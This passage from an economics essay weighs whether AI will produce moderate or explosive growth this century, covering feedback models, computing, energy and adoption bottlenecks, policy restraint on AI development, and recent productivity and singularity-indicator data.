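If AI continues past patterns, the three paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years. In this simulation, most of the coming century therefore hardly depends on whether machines can ever do the last few per cent of tasks, a question that takes up much of the debate about explosive growth. If automation is fast, with machines improving as they did in the computer industry, the paths diverge within decades. A permanent need for human work would then end the burst of growth, but only after it had changed the world.

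### Why 19% growth could take centuries to arrive

For the case in between, Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ (phi). Suppose output and research spending both rise 1%. With β at 3 and no duplicated effort, the stock of ideas eventually grows by a third of a per cent. In their slow simulation, 1% more ideas makes machines 4.13% better and people 0.5% better, which raises income by about 2.9% after extra investment in machines. A third of a per cent more ideas therefore raises income by about 0.95%. This is the further growth that follows from the first 1%, so Φ is 0.95.

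When Φ is below 1, the rounds of feedback shrink and long-run growth of income per person settles at

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1%, this gives 0.95 × 1% / 0.05, or 19% a year. Each extra 1% of people raises income per person by 0.95% in the first round, 0.90% in the second and so on, and the rounds add up to 19%. If Φ is above 1, the rounds grow and so does the growth rate, until output becomes infinite.

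A forecast of 19% growth sounds incompatible with a moderate century, but the formula gives only the destination. A simplified version of the model, in which capital's share of income is already constant, gives the speed of the journey:

yearly percentage change in the growth rate = n − g × (1 − Φ)/Φ

When g, the current growth rate of income per person, is 2%, it rises by about 0.9% of itself a year, to 2.02%. It reaches about 2.4% after 20 years, 2.8% after 40 and 4.6% after a century, a somewhat faster rise than in the full simulation. It passes 10% after about 225 years.

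The same equation shows how the century depends on Φ and population when growth starts at 2%:

| Φ | Average growth over 100 years, population growing 1% a year | Eventually | Average growth over 100 years, population constant | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1% | 1.1% | Fades to zero |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 4% | 1.6% | Fades to zero |
| 0.95 | 3.2% | 19% | 1.9% | Fades to zero |
| 1 | 3.5% | Keeps rising | 2.0% | 2% forever |
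| 1.1 | 4.2% | Infinite after about 190 years | 2.2% | Infinite after 550 years |
| 1.4 | Over 10% | Infinite after about 100 years | 3.0% | Infinite after 175 years |

With a constant population, growth stays at 2% forever only if Φ is exactly 1, which is the knife-edge problem. But growth stays moderate for a century at any Φ between about 0.45 and 1.6, so an economy can look steady for a lifetime while heading toward stagnation or explosive growth. The knife-edge objection is therefore a strong argument against expecting 2% growth forever, but a weak one against expecting moderate growth until 2126.

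In models where people do the research, a population that stops growing makes stagnation more likely. With Φ close to 1, it also removes the push towards 19% growth. If the world's population levels off later this century, as the UN projects, growth in the simulated economy would stay closer to 2% than it does on Jones and Tonetti's own path. If the population instead shrank 0.5% a year from the start, growth would average about 1.5% over the century and end at 1.1%.

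### How the revisions changed the answer

Jones and Tonetti's January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used a σ of 0.5. Machines' lead was 6.2 points a year and Φ was 1.40, so growth eventually exploded even if people always had some tasks to do. In March, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.3, which reduced Φ to 0.95, and growth no longer exploded if people always had some tasks.

The forecast for this century changed much less. In the January version, income in 2060 was 19% higher with accelerating growth than with constant growth. The difference was 13% in March and 15% in May. Two versions give completely different forecasts for the distant future but fairly similar ones for the next few decades, as one would expect if the feedback is slow.

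The fate of growth after that depends on the chatbot's estimates. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that links Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If people improve 0.5% a year, σ is 0.3 and total output grows 3% a year, an automation rate of 1.5% gives a Φ of 0.88 and eventual growth of about 7% a year. A rate of 2% gives a Φ of 1.12 and an explosion. Nobody can measure automation across an entire economy accurately enough to tell 1.5% from 2%, so we can't use the model to tell which of these futures past patterns imply.

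### AI as the next electricity

Growth could also stay moderate without speeding up if AI keeps growth from fading, as electricity and semiconductors may have done. Jones calls this "business as usual" future pessimistic but possible.

This is less of a coincidence than it sounds. At a return to research (r) of 0.32, income growth of 2% needs research input to rise 3.75% a year. Suppose the number of human researchers stays constant, and AI is so abundant that only the remaining human tasks limit research. Research input then grows at the required rate if AI takes over 1.8% of those tasks each year with σ at 0.5, or 2.5% with σ at 0.3. Both rates are close to the historical rate of 1.7% for the whole economy. After a century, people would still do about 16% of today's human research tasks in the first case and 8% in the second.

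Automation at roughly its historical pace would therefore just about make up for a research workforce that no longer grows. It wouldn't have to match the required pace exactly, since moderate growth is compatible with AI taking over about 1% to 5% of the remaining human research tasks each year, depending on σ.

Some forecasts for the next decade imply that AI's effects will be small enough for growth to stay moderate. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points. Even with the extra capital that would follow, the larger estimate would raise income growth only from 2% to about 3.2%. But both estimates cover a single decade, and neither shows what would happen once AI did most research.

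### Constant growth while automation continues

In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu describe another way growth can stay moderate, which depends on two opposing forces. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over more tasks, but falls when machines get better at tasks they already do, because those tasks become cheap. Jones and Tonetti explain that if the two forces balance, the economy can follow a balanced growth path even though automation is far from complete and never stops.

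Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did about 19% of tasks in American private business in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks every year, people will do about 3.5% of today's tasks a century later. Someone who looked only at growth and the split of income between workers and owners might notice nothing unusual, even though machines would have taken over more than four-fifths of the tasks people do now.

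This is an attractive explanation of the past, since both growth and capital's share were fairly stable while machines spread through the economy. It is less clear why the balance should hold in future. In Benjamin Jones and Liu's full model, automation results from innovation within the economy, but constant growth without a growing population still needs some exact condition, as Growiec's theorem implies.

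The two teams also disagree about how fast machines have improved. For manufacturing, Benjamin Jones and Liu find that machines' average productivity at their tasks has grown little since 1960. Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in every industry they studied. Part of the difference arises because Benjamin Jones and Liu assume that people never improve at a task and that only automation and better machines raise productivity. The disagreement matters for forecasts because the speed at which machines improve helps determine Φ, which determines whether growth eventually fades or explodes.

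### How slowly AI would have to enter research

All these moderate paths require AI's contribution to research to grow slowly. Research input has to grow by roughly 2% to 7.5% a year, but the supply of AI labour has grown far faster. Better software alone has let a fixed stock of chips do about 2.5 times as much work each year as the year before, and purchases of new chips have increased the supply further.

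If AI work could easily make up for scarce human work, as in the 13% condition for explosive growth, such a fast-growing input would leave very little room for moderate growth. Suppose AI labour grows 2.5-fold a year and the number of human researchers is constant. Income growth then stays between 1% and 4% only while AI does about 2% to 8% of research tasks. If AI did 20% of them, growth would rise towards 10% a year. AI labour can't grow 2.5-fold a year for a century, but a decade at that rate, with AI doing 20% of research tasks, would be enough to push income growth above the moderate range.

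Strong bottlenecks make it much easier for growth to stay moderate, because growth then depends more on how fast AI takes over new tasks than on the amount of AI labour. Even so, AI may take over tasks in AI research faster than 5% a year. Even if AI had taken five years to reach the 26% share of research and development work that Anthropic reported for August 2026, the rate would have been about 6% a year.

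But AI research is a small part of the world's research. The moderate paths depend on medicine, agriculture and engineering advancing at closer to their historical pace, which they may well do.

### What critics of the slow simulation would change

Economists and AI forecasters can agree about how capable AI will become and still expect very different growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' disagreement about growth comes mainly from their views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from their views on the pace of AI progress. Kling (2026) considers it a fairly standard view among economists that weak links will delay the large gains from AI (*AI links, 8/21/2026*).

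Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI, and that an economist could have built it ten years ago. It has a single stock of ideas, so an idea that improves AI counts the same as one that improves tractors. The model therefore can't represent AI systems that improve themselves. Coey would add a separate stock of AI ideas and a supply of digital workers that grows with investment. He also objects to relying on more than forty years of data, because he thinks the most relevant evidence comes from the last three to five years.

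He admits that these changes are much easier to suggest than to model, but the lack of a separate loop for AI is a real weakness. The models that include one, such as those behind the 13% threshold, produce much faster growth than the slow simulation.

Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but disputes the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, which is too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of tasks. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and AI to outperform people by then at whatever tasks growth requires.

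The model gives a sense of how large a break from the past this would be. When capital's share of income is stable and people improve 0.5% a year, income growth equals 0.5% plus the automation rate divided by 0.7. The table shows the share of remaining human tasks that machines would have to take over each year:

| Growth of income per person | Required automation rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 2.4% |
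| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 17% |

By this formula, the historical rate of 1.7% should have produced growth of nearly 3%. Jones and Tonetti attribute the shortfall to a drag from other sources and assume this drag will fade. Sustained growth above 4% would then need automation only about 1.4 times as fast as in the past, a modest increase for a technology as general as AI. The 30% growth that Bayesian Investor expects by 2040 would need automation about ten times as fast as in the past, in hospitals and on building sites as well as in offices.

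The critics are probably right that the slow simulation understates what AI will do, because it assumes that AI will automate work no faster than earlier machines did for a given amount of new ideas. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But the evidence for much faster automation still comes mostly from software and tests of well-defined tasks, and most of the work people still do is of other kinds. If robots take over that work soon, Bayesian Investor expects the remaining limits on growth to be things like energy.

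## Physical inputs, slow adoption and deliberate limits

Energy would still limit growth even if AI and robots could do every job. Researchers would also need computers to test their ideas, companies would need time to build factories and change how they work, and governments might decide to slow AI down. Most growth models leave these limits out. Any of them could hold back explosive growth, and a strict enough limit on AI could turn moderate growth into stagnation.

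### Computing power for experiments

Suppose AI provides unlimited thinking, but the number of chips available for experiments stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that AI software can still improve explosively in some cases. The result depends on σ, which here measures how easily more thinking makes up for less computing power:

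- If σ is above 1, careful thinking can replace large experiments, and an explosion only requires returns to research (r) above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1 and thinking has half the weight in research, r has to be above 2. Every central estimate for software is lower than that.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

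They estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means thinking and computing can easily replace each other.

The second estimate uses the number of experiments instead of raw computing power. As the leading AI models got bigger, a realistic test of a new idea needed more computing, so experiments became more expensive relative to staff. On this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

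The second approach seems more realistic, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of its training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

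The evidence therefore barely constrains σ, which makes a software explosion less likely than estimates of r alone suggest. Tadepalli's simulations of such an explosion leave out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiments, training and running AI researchers as three separate uses of computing power, any of which could become the bottleneck.

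If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips stops the loop inside AI companies. With σ at 0.5 and research spending split evenly between thinking and computing, even unlimited thinking only doubles the speed of research. But more chips can be made, so the loop through the whole economy can continue as higher output pays for them. If the stock doubled every two years, it would grow 32-fold in a decade. A shortage of computing power would probably delay a wider acceleration by years rather than decades, unless the computing power needed for each experiment grew as fast as the stock of chips.

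### Paying for the machines

An automated economy still has to build its machines out of its own output. In the earlier example of full automation, the economy grew 2% a year by investing 20% of its output. With the same technology, 10% growth would require investing 43%. Even if people consumed nothing, growth couldn't exceed 30%.

Growth therefore depends heavily on how much people save. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the economy grows at one rate or the other depending on how saving responds. A decade of growth at 11.7% would be a radical transformation, while growth at 2.2% would be hard to distinguish from that of the past 150 years.

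This limit loosens as technology improves and each machine produces more. The need to save therefore mainly causes delay, although the delay could be long if machine owners spent most of their new income.

### The case for 4% to 5%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they expect the economy to grow far more slowly. They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4% to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast.

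They suggest considering how rich people will be on a given date before considering growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. This approach is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it can't show that a tenfold rise is impossible.

Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. Their objection is that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

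- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The first two are the most doubtful, for the same reasons that unautomated tasks hold growth back. The fifth may not be necessary, because replacing workers with machines can raise growth a lot even when technology improves at its usual pace.

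Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays if, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person has risen at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. His opponent is the philosopher William MacAskill, and two other pairs made the same bet. The odds are 4 to 1, so the bet is fair if the probability of such growth is 20%.

Neither the bet nor the argument covers the whole century, and Moll and Imas say they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. If income grew 4.7% a year for 15 years and 2% a year for the other 85, it would be about 11 times as high at the end of the century, having grown by an average of 2.4% a year. Growth of 4.7% a year for the full hundred years would be a radical transformation.

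### What slow adoption changes

Delay alone does little to keep a century moderate, since a decade of 15% growth counts as radical transformation whether it starts in 2035 or 2065. Slow adoption makes a difference when it also spreads the gain over more years. The table assumes that AI eventually multiplies income by a fixed amount, on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year:

| Total gain from AI | Yearly growth if it arrives over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years | Average for the century |
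|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.3% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 3 times | 13.8% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 5 times | 19.8% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| 10 times | 28.4% | 14.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |

If output gains are between about twofold and sevenfold, whether growth stays moderate depends on the speed of adoption. Smaller gains leave growth moderate even if they arrive within a decade, and larger ones push the century's average above 4% however slowly they arrive. Most of the earlier estimates of the output gain from unlimited cognitive work fall in the lower part of this range or below it. So if AI automates cognitive work but not much else, slow adoption could easily keep growth moderate.

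Past technologies took a long time to spread. One forecast in the economist Tom Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) assumes that productivity booms begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted it. The delay is partly because firms have to train staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. In the model in Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (2026), this work diverts people from making goods, so measured productivity falls before it rises.

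AI could spread faster than electricity did, since a company can start using a new model without rewiring a factory. AI systems might also help organisations reorganise. But hospitals, builders and governments would still have to change procedures, contracts and buildings, so a delay of one or two decades seems plausible for much of the economy.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which, by 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, American GDP grows 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

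### A model with investment costs that still grows rapidly

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, models some of these obstacles. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software. More computing power allows AI to do more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment. But expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly costs extra, and tasks are hard to substitute for each other.

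Growth still accelerates early. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that it can exceed 20% a year once AI is able to do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do about 50% to 70% of tasks. They then added three more obstacles:

- AI companies capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less.
- Investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do.
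- Workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks.

With all three in place, growth still reaches 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks. The model includes no technological progress outside AI, so this result probably doesn't depend on Moll and Imas's fifth assumption.

But GATE's short-term predictions are much too high. Its default settings imply 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, far more than it did. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world invests too little, but admit they can't fully explain the gap.

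The model also counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it. It doesn't include the slow spread of technology between firms or the robots needed for physical work. GATE is therefore good evidence that the cost of investment alone doesn't keep growth in single digits, but it provides little evidence about Moll and Imas's first assumption, that automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.

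### Energy and heat

Energy use that grows 2.3% a year rises about tenfold in a century. The world now uses energy at an average rate of roughly 20 terawatts, so after a century of such growth it would need 200. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity produce about 36 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying 200 terawatts would take 5.6 million square kilometres of them, or about 4% of the world's land. Nuclear power could supply the same amount, counted as heat, with around 67,000 large reactors, about 150 times as many as exist today.

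Either would be an enormous project, but a century is a long time to build it. The limits on land are further away. Magnus Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy that energy growth of 2.3% a year would require covering all land with solar panels in less than 350 years. That seems to assume nearly perfect panels, and with ordinary ones the land would be covered in about 250 years.

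Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Spread over the earth's surface, 200 terawatts is 0.4 watts per square metre, which is about a tenth of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and would eventually raise temperatures by roughly 0.3°C. Solar power would add less, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

Moderate income growth may not need this much energy. American energy use growth averaged 2.9% a year for about 350 years, but Vinding notes that it has been slower since around 1980, while incomes have continued to rise. If income grows 2% a year, population stays constant and the energy needed per dollar of output falls 1% a year, energy use rises only 2.7-fold in a century.

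Better machines can't deliver savings like this forever. Electric motors already turn about 90% of their energy into motion, so further savings must increasingly come from people spending more on things that use little energy, such as medical knowledge or entertainment. Karnofsky's argument about atoms suggests that this shift can't continue for thousands of years, but a century of moderate growth doesn't require much of it.

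If explosive growth raised energy use by 10% a year, however, energy use would be 100 times today's level after 48 years, and the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling carbon dioxide. After about 92 years, people would release more heat than the earth absorbs from the sun. Growth at that rate would have to stop, move into space or become much less dependent on energy. But a decade of it would multiply energy use by only 2.6, so a radical transformation could happen before heat limited growth.

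### Land, minerals and better chips

Land and minerals could still slow growth, because production depends partly on them and investment cannot replace them. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, this makes little difference to whether growth explodes. Suppose these fixed inputs account for 10% of production, at the expense of labour. An extra 1% of AI labour in production then raises output by 0.83% instead of 1%. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the share needed for explosive growth rises only from 13.3% to 13.6%, because most of the feedback comes from research.

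This result assumes that other inputs can replace land fairly easily. If they can't, fixed inputs put a ceiling on output, as services that only people can provide did in the earlier example. With the same 10% share and σ of 0.5, the ceiling is ten times the starting level. The economy could take a century to reach it, or only two decades. Technology that gets more from each hectare, as farming technology has, raises the ceiling.

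A limit on better chips would matter more, since chip research provides two-thirds of the feedback in the model. Vinding argues that silicon chips are close to their physical limits and that it's unclear whether anything will replace them. If chips stopped improving, the threshold would rise from 13% to 39% of tasks. This would delay an explosion until AI was doing the additional tasks, which might take decades if robots developed slowly.

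### Choosing slower growth

Societies could also decide that rapid growth isn't worth the danger. Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises income 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. People can switch it off at any time, after which income stays level. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

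g > δ × v

where g is the growth that AI provides, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and v is the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year.

For Americans today, v is about 6. The 10% gain is larger than the expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so they should start using the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so v rises. They should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

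How soon people stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a risk of about 4%.

Only the first case is a radical transformation. In the second, growth averages 5.8% over the first decade, even if ordinary growth of 2% resumes after the AI is switched off. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI helps them live longer, because the possible gain and loss are then both measured in years of life.

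The model shows that rich societies could reasonably choose moderate growth, but not that they would manage to achieve it. It assumes a single decision for everyone, whereas a country that stops may fall behind one that doesn't.

### How long could restraint last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) discusses two of several current proposals for solving this problem, both from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each AI company and the government would set a maximum. In the other, called Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and check data centres.

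Gan models how long two rival countries would keep to a pause. Each gains from the lower risk but could also get ahead by secretly continuing. Monitoring deters this only if the other country has time to respond. That time shrinks during the pause, because growing computing power lets a secret project advance faster. In Gan's example, a country 6 months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months two years into it.

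| Conditions | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 19 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

Even the longest of these is only about half of Plan A's five years. Gan's numbers are illustrative and rest on assumed costs and benefits, so the exact months mean little. Growing computing power is a more general problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI company's computing power quadruples every year. A company that starts a year late can repeat the same research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If this continued for five years, it would need only about one two-thousandth.

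A lasting agreement would therefore have to limit chips as well as AI models. Gan points out that rivals have reached difficult agreements before, including limits on nuclear weapons and a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the ozone treaty dates from 1987, so even this success has lasted less than 40 years, and it didn't require countries to give up a major source of economic growth. Restraint seems achievable for a few years, but to last a century it would have to survive many changes of government, and cheaper computers would keep making cheating easier.

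A pause in AI development also wouldn't necessarily keep growth moderate. Under Plan A, companies could still run more copies of AI systems that matched top human experts. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, the threshold for explosive growth would rise only from 13% to 15% if software stopped improving but AI continued to take over tasks everywhere else.

To hold down growth itself, governments would have to restrict how widely businesses and laboratories use AI. If they kept AI out of research altogether, growth would depend on human researchers again and would probably fall to around 1% a year. To keep growth moderate but well above that, governments would have to allow AI to do some research but not too much, and keep adjusting the rules as AI improved.

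## Signs that growth is speeding up or slowing down

Economic statistics should eventually show whether growth is leaving the moderate range. The mechanisms that could slow, steady or speed up growth each predict something different:

| Main force | What we should see |
|---|---|
| People do the research and ideas get harder to find | Productivity growth drifts down, even if research spending keeps rising |
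| AI takes over research | AI improves at a rising pace, then productivity growth rises across the economy |
| Unautomated tasks hold growth back | AI's tasks get much cheaper, spending shifts to work people still do, and total output grows little faster |
| Machines take over tasks at the historical pace | Growth and capital's share of income both stay roughly level |

Most of these signs take years to appear, and several could have other causes.

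### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) proposes six tests for whether the American economy is nearing a singularity, in which progress in information technology makes growth keep speeding up. The paper sets the threshold at 20% annual growth.

The tests come from a simple model in which production uses labour, which hardly grows, and information capital, such as computers and software, which keeps improving. If information capital easily replaces labour (an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1), its share of all inputs rises until machines make nearly everything, including better machines, and growth rises without limit. If σ is below 1, information capital's share shrinks and growth slows. In the working paper version, Nordhaus (2015) simulates an economy with σ at 1.25 and capital that improves 10% a year. Growth exceeds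 the range of his chart after about 70 years, and it passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%.

In 1965, the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon believed that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus points out that Simon wrongly assumed capital's share of income would stay almost constant.

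| Test | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Does capital easily replace labour? | Unclear, with estimates of σ close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but slowly |
| Is capital growing ever faster than output? | No |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but slowly |
| Do official statistics miss a surge in productivity? | No |

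Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. Both of his tests that came out positive put it about a century away. From 2000 to 2013, capital's share of income rose by about 0.47 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Software, research and information equipment grew from about 3% of private capital in 1960 to 9% in 2012, so they would need more than another century to dominate.

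These dates assume that both trends continue at their past pace, but both would speed up in a singularity. The tests are therefore better at showing that an explosion had not begun than at predicting when one might. Participants in an online discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, made a similar point. One accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity but would still give one a meaningful probability.

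Some technologists argue that official statistics understate productivity growth because they overlook the value of free online services. Nordhaus estimated that the time people spent on the internet for personal use was worth about 0.7% of GDP in 2015. Even if that value had been zero in 1995, including it would have raised annual productivity growth between 1995 and 2015 by only 0.04 percentage points.

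He also checked whether the Baumol effect was slowing growth, using up to 90 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as the bottleneck argument implies. But in the industries with the best data, this reduced growth in consumption by no more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. Internet access was an exception, taking a larger share of spending as its price fell. Bottlenecks in consumer spending have therefore slowed growth only slightly so far, though they would matter more if some prices fell much faster than they ever have.

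### The same tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates and extends the tests every month. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six indicators. It dropped two that it found too hard to measure regularly, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it was unsure which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise before a singularity, but in the earlier example of full automation, better technology doubled what each unit of capital produced, which would halve the ratio.

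For each of its 12 indicators, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate how much the indicator would normally vary around its 2010 level. It then compares the latest year with the simulations. A value at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. The ratings on 1 July 2026 were:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
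| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and output per hour; energy use; two measures of how far capital has replaced labour along whole supply chains |

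The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the 12 indicators rate mild or strong. Only two or three would do so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators moved independently, but several of the six measure closely related things. Both strong ratings come from upward trends that began long before modern AI, and continuing trends count as evidence because the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010.

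The neutral rating for electronics manufacturing may be the most informative. The lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to the owners of capital, including at every supplier. That share would be 100% if machines could build more machines without any workers, but it is flat or falling slightly. Chip research provides most of the feedback in the model behind the 13% threshold, and that feedback also depends on factories to turn better designs into more computing power. There is no sign yet that those factories can run without people. But a low share is weaker evidence than it seems, because automated tasks become cheap and can then make up less of each dollar spent.

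Real interest rates are now rated as mild evidence in the tracker, up from neutral in an earlier version. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand higher interest. But heavy government borrowing can also raise rates, so rates alone are a poor test of whether people expect faster growth.

### What has happened to productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is the most direct measure of whether AI is making the economy more efficient. In the United States, it grew 3.0% in 2024 and, in preliminary figures, 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. It grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. All three rates are in the moderate range, and the last two are close to the long-run growth of American income.

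Quarterly figures are much less reliable, since extrapolating from a single quarter could lead to a forecast of either stagnation or a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised annualized productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025 up to 5.2%. Quartz (2026) reported a rate of only 0.3% for the first quarter of 2026, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported 3.6% for the third.

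Small changes in growth can take decades to detect. As a rough illustration, suppose annual productivity growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. A rise from 2% to 3% would be fairly clear after a decade, but a rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 36 years to become as clear. A jump to 10% would be obvious almost immediately.

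A slowdown would be just as hard to detect. According to the equation used earlier for human research, if research input stopped growing today, TFP growth would fall from 1.3% to about 0.9% a year over the next decade, a difference smaller than the standard error. Current data are therefore strong evidence that radical transformation has not started, but we can't tell from them whether growth is gradually slowing.

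*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly because of changes that began before businesses started using generative AI. Most firms still use AI very little or not at all. The clearest effects are in investment, where spending on data centres has climbed sharply and pushed up the prices of memory chips and other components.

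Usage figures are consistent with this. In *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, The Economist reports that only 5.7% of American work hours involved generative AI by mid-2025. If AI made those hours 15% more productive, it would have raised output by about 0.9% since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or a third of a percentage point a year. That gain would be valuable but too small to see in the annual figures.

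Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics disagrees. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is already making a large contribution to productivity growth. His evidence is that output in information and communications technology has risen while employment there has fallen. This is reasonable evidence about one sector. But companies in that sector also sell the equipment and services that the AI boom requires, so their output could rise even if AI did little for other businesses.

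Investors may be a better guide to expectations than productivity data. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) note that the five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to make about twice that in 2026. They find that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify this kind of spending. If the sector made up 5% of the economy, that would raise total output by only about 5%, so even very optimistic AI investors may not expect explosive growth across the whole economy.

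### How much research AI can already do

If AI sets off explosive growth, the signs should appear in research first. In 2026, AI's progress in research has been much faster than any change in the productivity statistics.

The Federal Reserve paper cites OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. OpenAI published the solution in September. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Their combined hours equal about 440 years of full-time work for one person. In November came a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with the help of AI.

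Mathematics needs no experiments, so AI should speed it up more than most fields. But a proof may take decades to affect production, if it ever does.

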